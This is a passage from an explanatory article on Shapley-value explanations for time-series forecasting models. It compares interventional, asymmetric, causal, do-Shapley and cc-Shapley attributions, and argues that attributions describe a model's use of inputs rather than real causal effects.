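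This simulation used a tree model trained on a table of customers, but a neural network trained on time series would have the same problem because it also learns from correlations.

Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, show that a variable with no effect on the target can get a higher Shapley value than every real cause. In their example, three independent variables cause a target and also cause a fourth variable, $S$, which does not affect the target. The worth of a coalition of variables is the share of the target's variance that a linear model explains using only them. Each real cause gets a Shapley value of 0.165, while $S$ gets 0.255 because it is a noisy summary of all three causes. Removing $S$ from the full model would not reduce the explained variance, since the three causes explain 75% with or without it.

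Ma and Tourani also prove that the individual terms of a Shapley value contain more causal information than their sum. In their setting, a direct cause or direct effect of the target improves the prediction no matter which other variables the model already has, while any other variable adds nothing for at least one set of those variables. Averaging over the coalitions hides this difference. In a forecast, time order would then rule out effects of the target, leaving only direct causes. This test works only if the data include every common cause. If they omit outages, for example, complaints would pass the test without being a direct cause.

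### Equal errors, different lag profiles

Cortesi and colleagues found that equally accurate networks trained on the same data can have different lag profiles. If a lag profile described the process that produced the data, these profiles should be similar. The researchers trained networks to forecast the daily volatility of S&P 500 stocks, meaning how much each price fluctuates, from the previous 100 days. They combined four architectures with three optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, and trained each combination 13 times.

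On 564,795 test observations, the average errors of the 12 combinations ranged from 0.575 to 0.591, where 1 is no better than always forecasting the mean. In 59 of the 66 pairwise comparisons, the difference was not statistically significant. A simple linear model based on average volatility over the past week, month and quarter had a lower error than all of them, at 0.567.

The lag profiles differed more clearly. LSTMs trained with the optimisers Adam and Muon had almost the same average error (0.577 and 0.578), but those trained with Adam relied mostly on recent days, while those trained with Muon also gave considerable weight to a band of days in the middle of the window. The convolutional networks relied mostly on recent days with every optimiser, but the pattern over the older days varied.

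The LSTM profiles come from KernelSHAP with only 25 cluster centres as the background. KernelSHAP used the same centres for both optimisers' networks, so the difference between their profiles can't come from an unlucky draw for one network. The centres could still distort one profile more than the other, because the networks may respond differently to averaged windows.

Comparing the forecasts directly avoids this problem. Cortesi and colleagues retrained the networks with the same starting weights and data order but changed the optimiser and its settings. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this altered the forecasts 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as changing the starting weights did with either optimiser. In all 12, the two networks' forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7%. The networks had therefore learned different functions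 that were about equally accurate.

Volatility changes slowly, so neighbouring days are correlated, and training settings influence how a network divides weight among them. Cortesi and colleagues therefore say their profiles show how the networks depend on past data, not how the market works. Matching profiles would not have shown how the market works either, because every good forecaster in the outage example would rely on complaints, even though complaints do not cause outages.

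### Asymmetric Shapley values

Several researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the Shapley calculation. Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, distinguishes the question "Why did my model predict a person has cancer?" from "What caused my model to predict a person has cancer?" If a model's only input is whether a person smokes, the answer to the first question is smoking, while the answer to the second can include a gene that makes people more likely to smoke. Neither question is about what causes cancer, and Basu warns that a variable can matter for a model's output but be irrelevant to the real outcome.

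Interventional SHAP answers the first question because, as Janzing and colleagues argued, setting a model's input does not change the real features. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) addresses the second by restricting the order in which features join the coalition, so that known causes join before their effects. It uses the conditional value function. This restriction gives up the symmetry property but keeps the other three Shapley properties.

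In the chain of repeat calls, lag 2 must join first. When both lags equal 1, lag 2 raises the expected forecast from 0 to 0.8, and lag 1 then adds the remaining 0.2. Each lag gets credit only for what the older lags did not already predict.

The method needs only a partial causal order, but when each time step has one variable, the time order is a complete causal order. The lags can then join the coalition in only one order, so a window of 100 lags requires 101 coalitions instead of $2^{100}$. The analyst still has to estimate the conditional distribution of the absent lags for each coalition.

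Frye and colleagues tested the method on a recurrent network that detects epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded at 178 time steps. The asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary SHAP values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. The running total of the asymmetric values closely matched the accuracy of separate networks trained on increasingly long stretches of the signal.

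This is good evidence that the values measure how much information each step adds to the earlier ones. It is not evidence about what causes the seizure, because the seizure produces the signal. The first 25 steps get most of the credit because they are added first. Each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of continuous brain activity, with or without a seizure, so adding the steps in reverse would probably give most of the credit to the last few.

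### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues allow every order of joining and change the value function instead:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The intervention now applies to the real features, so setting one of them can change others. In the chain, setting lag 2 to 1 raises the expected value of lag 1 to 0.8, but setting lag 1 doesn't change lag 2, which came an hour earlier. Lag 2 adds 0.8 if it joins first and nothing if second, an average of 0.4. Lag 1 adds 1 if it joins first and 0.2 if second, an average of 0.6. Heskes and colleagues also divide each value into a direct and an indirect part. The 0.4 for lag 2 is entirely indirect, because the model doesn't use lag 2.

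Conditional SHAP gives the same 0.4 and 0.6 here, but the causal values would differ if the lags were correlated for a reason other than repeat calls. Suppose nobody rings twice, and a long outage made both hours busy. Setting lag 2 would then leave lag 1 unchanged, so the causal values would be 0 for lag 2 and 1 for lag 1, while the conditional values would stay the same. The call records could look identical with or without repeat calls, so the analyst has to know from another source whether people ring again.

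The shapr package from Jullum and colleagues also computes asymmetric and causal values. Users must arrange the features into groups in causal order, and for causal values they must also state which groups have hidden common causes. The order is easy to supply for lagged inputs, but it is much harder to tell which groups have hidden common causes.

Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can change when the analyst adds a causal link of zero strength. Suppose the alarm returns 1 if exactly one of two hours was busy, and the hours are independent and equally likely to be busy or quiet. When the alarm is on, each hour has an ordinary SHAP value of 0.25. If the analyst adds a zero-strength link from lag 2 to lag 1, lag 2 has to join before lag 1, and the asymmetric values become 0 for lag 2 and 0.5 for lag 1. Causal values would stay at 0.25 each.

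Both methods still explain the model's output. In the outage example, the model multiplies complaints by 0.5, so setting complaints to 2 raises the forecast by 1, and both methods give complaints the full credit. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* says causal Shapley values ensure that credit reflects causal influence instead of spurious correlation, and calls the distinction between root causes and downstream effects vital for simulating fiscal policy. This claim about credit is too strong, because the credit reflects influence on the forecast, and only if the analyst's causal assumptions are right. A government that used such values to choose a tax policy could still change the forecast without changing the economic outcome, as with deleting complaints.

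### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

Do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace the model's output with the real outcome $Y$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Complaints now get a value of zero, provided the analyst's causal graph has no arrow from complaints to calls. If the graph has both a possible arrow and a hidden common cause, the data can't determine the effect (it is not identifiable), and the method produces no value. The zero therefore comes from what the analyst already knew about complaints.

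The original approach needed a separate formula and separate models for each coalition. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) instead train one model of the whole system that follows the given graph, and use it to simulate every intervention. They assume that the graph is known, that the effects are identifiable, that the samples are independent, and that every combination of values is possible. The last two assumptions can fail for time series, because overlapping windows are not independent samples, and a window that contains both hourly rainfall and its running total can't take every combination of values.

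Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, make the method easier to use. They prove that if each variable's individual effect is identifiable, so are the effects of all coalitions, so 100 lags require 100 checks instead of $2^{100}$. They also reduce the computation by grouping coalitions that must have the same value. If each hour affects only the next one, setting lag 1 makes all the older lags irrelevant, and 100 lags produce only about 100 different values. If every lag also affects the outcome directly, grouping no longer reduces the computation. Their examples use causal graphs learned from tabular data.

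*Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the graph from data, so the analyst does not have to draw it. It uses causal discovery, which infers causal links from statistical patterns, and includes each feature's estimated total effect in its attributions. Causal discovery can help when the data contain enough information, but it could not distinguish between the two explanations for complaints and calls, because both produce identical data.

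### Inputs that explain other inputs

A forecasting model may use one input only to adjust another. Suppose advertising brought in 200 extra calls last hour that will not recur, while the rest of the demand will continue. The best forecast subtracts those 200 calls from last hour's total. If the background sample consists of hours without advertising, SHAP gives advertising an attribution of −200 calls, as if advertising kept customers from calling, although its real effect on the next hour is zero.

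Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-glucose test for diabetes. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise glucose, so a high reading after a large breakfast is weaker evidence of diabetes than the same reading on an empty stomach. Shapley values based on conditional expectations therefore give carbohydrates a negative attribution, as if breakfast protected against the disease. This is collider bias, which arises when an analysis holds fixed a variable that two others both influence. Martin and Haufe find that causal Shapley values have the same problem in this example.

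Their alternative, cc-Shapley, observes the feature of interest and sets the others by intervention. The contribution of feature $X_j$ to a coalition $S$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid X_j, do(S)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(S)\bigr]$$

If someone sets the glucose level artificially, it contains no information about diabetes, so breakfast has nothing to explain away and gets zero.

A feature can have a nonzero cc-Shapley value without affecting the outcome. If the company records outages and includes them as a second feature, complaints of 2 still have a cc-Shapley value of 0.5, because complaints are a sign of an outage when nothing else is known. Martin and Haufe want to keep such associations. Diabetes raises glucose, so glucose is relevant to a diagnosis, but its do-Shapley value is zero because changing glucose would not change whether the patient has the disease.

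The table compares the methods on the chain with both lags equal to 1, and on the outage example with complaints equal to 2 and outages unrecorded.

| Method | Chain: lag 2, lag 1 | Complaints | Causal knowledge needed | Use with time series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional SHAP | 0, 1 | 1 | None | Common |
| Asymmetric | 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | A partial causal order | Tested on a recurrent network for brain activity |
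| Causal | 0.4, 0.6 | 1 | A partial order and the location of hidden common causes | Bicycle-rental illustration treats each day as a separate case |
| do-Shapley | 0.4, 0.6 | 0 if the graph has no arrow to calls | A full graph with identifiable effects | Parafita and colleagues assume independent samples |
| cc-Shapley | 0.4, 0.6 | 1, but this breaks its assumptions | A full graph without hidden common causes | Martin and Haufe tested only static data |

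None of these methods gives the lags their total effects of 0.8 and 1, because the attributions have to add up to 1. If the manager wants to know what would happen after a change at lag 2, the analyst should estimate that effect directly instead of dividing up a forecast.

### From attributions to effects

Attributions can still be useful for suggesting what to investigate. Naviglio and Lillo based their formula for stock trades on attributions, then tested it on new data. The test supports the formula as a way of forecasting the next trade.

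Predicting the result of a new action is harder. Naviglio and Lillo cite research on investors who split a large order into many smaller trades. Models fitted to public market data can predict that the price moves almost in proportion to the amount traded and barely recovers afterwards. With real orders, the price typically moves less and less as trading continues, then partly reverses.

Other applied work too readily draws conclusions about the world from results about the model. Huang and colleagues say their time-series method gives "model-level causal insight", which is reasonable because the method masks parts of the input and measures how the output changes. But when it highlights the growth plate, where a young bone lengthens, they call that region the true determinant of the class labels and treat the result as visual evidence of a causal structure. The attribution shows only that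 the classifier uses that region, so any claim about bones depends on what was already known about anatomy.

A model's response can estimate a real effect if the data come from an experiment. Suppose the call centre texts customers about known faults in a randomly chosen half of all hours, and each message reduces the next hour's calls by 50. Random choice ensures that outages and other causes of calls are equally common in hours with and without a message. A linear model with enough data will learn a coefficient of −50. Against a background of all hours, SHAP gives the message an attribution of −25 in hours with one and +25 in hours without. The effect is the difference between these two attributions, −50, so neither one alone measures it.

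If the manager sends messages mainly during outages, the model may learn to predict more calls when a message is sent. The analyst then has to adjust for everything that affects both the decision to send a message and the number of calls, and leave out anything that the message itself changes. Otherwise, part of the message's effect will be attributed to another input, as happened with the sales calls in the customer simulation.

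With time series, these two rules can conflict. The number of calls last hour may influence whether the manager sends a message now, so the analyst should include it. But it may also result from an earlier message, in which case including it hides part of that message's effect. One solution is to estimate the effect of each message separately and adjust only for what happened before it. When the causal structure is unclear, Dillon and colleagues generally consider it safer to include a variable than to omit it, because wrongly including one tends to hide or split real effects, while wrongly omitting one tends to create false ones.

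If an important common cause is missing from the data, Dillon and colleagues recommend running an experiment or using a situation that is partly random. For example, if the company introduced the messages in one region several months before another, the analyst could compare how calls changed in the two regions. This assumes that calls would have followed similar trends in both regions without the messages.
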